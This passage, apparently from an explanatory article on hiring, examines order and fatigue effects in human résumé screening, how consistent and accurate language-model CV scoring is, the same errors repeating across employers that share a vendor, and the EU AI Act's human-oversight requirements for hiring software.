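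The correction improved the ranking in that test. In another test, 240 workers judged five circles, with every possible order used equally often. There the correction made the ranking worse, because the workers already had some idea of how large the circles would be. To allow for this, Wang and Pananjady added a setting for the number of items a screener is assumed to have seen beforehand. The larger that number, the less the correction changes the scores. In a third test, with ten circles, the correction did badly when it assumed no earlier items, but beat the raw scores when it assumed five or ten. An employer would have to estimate that number for each recruiter, and there is no reliable way yet to do so in real hiring.

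The correction also does nothing about fatigue. If a recruiter who has read 99 applications gives the next one 0.75 instead of the 0.80 it deserves, the method will put that candidate five places too low. The correction is most useful for the first few applications, and a recruiter can get much of the same benefit by scoring those again at the end. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the corrected ranking as a second opinion, so that a recruiter looks again at any candidate whose place changes a lot.

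### Replacing the reader with software

A program that scores each application separately does not tire, and its scores do not depend on the previous candidate. Language models can still give the same application different scores on different runs. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, ran four models seven times each on 572 CVs for 11 jobs. Two were OpenAI's language models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two were decision models, JEV and Laya, which choose between fixed answers without writing text.

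For each job, the researchers averaged a model's scores over the seven runs to find its top five candidates, then counted how many of those five were missing from the top five in a single run. They tested accuracy on a separate public dataset that labels 1,759 pairs of a CV and a job as suitable or unsuitable. The last column of the table shows the chance that a model scores a suitable pair higher than an unsuitable one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

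| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score, out of 100 | Share of top five missing in a single run | Suitable pairing scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 30% | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 18% | 64% |
| JEV | 0.5 points | 3% | 63% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 52% |

Laya gave the same scores every time but was hardly better than chance. Its consistency was also fragile, since adding one line with a name or a demographic detail to a CV pushed 12% to 24% of its top candidates out of the top five. The other three models were about equally accurate, although Luna's shortlist varied ten times as much as JEV's. None of them was very accurate, though some of the dataset's labels may be wrong.

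Much of the change in the language models' shortlists came from ties near the cut-off, and repeated runs would smooth it out. At the study's prices, scoring 120 applications seven times would cost about 66 cents with Luna and eight dollars with Sol. A recruiter would need 14 hours to read them seven times.

Earlier chatbots varied more. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared three runs of several chatbots and found good or excellent agreement between runs for most, but poor agreement for two. Different models can also give different judgements, as different recruiters do. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models did not all reach the same final judgement on 39% of résumés.

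Order also matters when a model evaluates several candidates at once. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 roles. When a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it chose. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models do better when the matching résumé is near the start of a list. Employers can avoid both problems by having the software score each application separately. Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass or fail decisions.

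Separate scoring doesn't protect candidates from differences in presentation. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidate profiles and presented each in five ways, for example as bullet points, as paragraphs or with more polished wording, without changing the qualifications. Across six small open models, changing the presentation changed the result of 29% to 46% of comparisons between two candidates, including cases where a tie became a preference. Even for the most accurate model, which put the stronger candidate first 78% of the time, 30% of comparisons changed.

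Simple keyword matching was far steadier, with only 4% to 5% of comparisons changing, but it put the stronger candidate first less than half the time. It was steadier partly because the rewritten résumés kept many of the keywords. The models were much smaller than the best available in 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current hiring software.

Employers now use AI for interviews as well. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a field experiment in which Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. People still made the hiring decisions. In simulations based on the results, combining human and AI screening led to the best matches.

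Applicants who can choose their interviewer tend to pick the one they expect to do better with, so an employer can learn something from the choice. When employers used that information, stronger applicants did better and weaker ones did worse than under random assignment. The experiment is good evidence that employers can use AI interviewers on a large scale in real hiring, but it did not test whether those interviewers judge the same answers more consistently than people do.

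### The same mistake every time

Inconsistency gives a misjudged candidate another chance. If five recruiters each have an independent 50% chance of rejecting a good candidate, the chance that all five reject the candidate is about 3%. If five employers use the same program, and it always rejects the same half of good candidates, all five employers reject that half.

Bommasani and colleagues found more of these repeated failures than chance would produce among applicants to the 156 employers that used pymetrics. They identified 42 models used for positions at more than one company, and any applicant scored by the same model got the same result at each. Pymetrics also kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so playing poorly on one day could count against someone throughout that period.

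For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company turned down was about the share expected by chance. The shared vendor is a likely explanation for the extra failures among pymetrics applicants, but the comparison does not prove this, because the two datasets differ in their jobs, countries and pass rates.

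Consistent software can also put a group at a disadvantage that overall figures hide. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But at 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the rate for Black applicants was significantly lower than that of the group with the highest rate, and less than four-fifths of it. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. New York City requires employers to have such tools audited for bias, but official guidance allows an audit to pool data from several employers, which could hide this pattern.

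An employer can look for repeated mistakes by having recruiters read a random sample of applications the software rejected. This works better for software than for a human screener, because fixing a consistent error once fixes it for every later applicant.

### What the law asks of human reviewers

The EU's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

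Bommasani and colleagues say these duties apply from 2 August 2026. However, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind, so employers should check the current timetable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them, it usually gives the person affected a right to human intervention.

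Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act limits how many cases a reviewer may handle, sets a minimum time for each or requires breaks. A reviewer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the Act doesn't specify this. Neither article covers a recruiter who reads every application without AI, however long the session.

A formal right to overrule the software can be almost useless when there are many applications. To review every application for an average position in the pymetrics data in one eight-hour day, a person working without a break would have 12 seconds for each.
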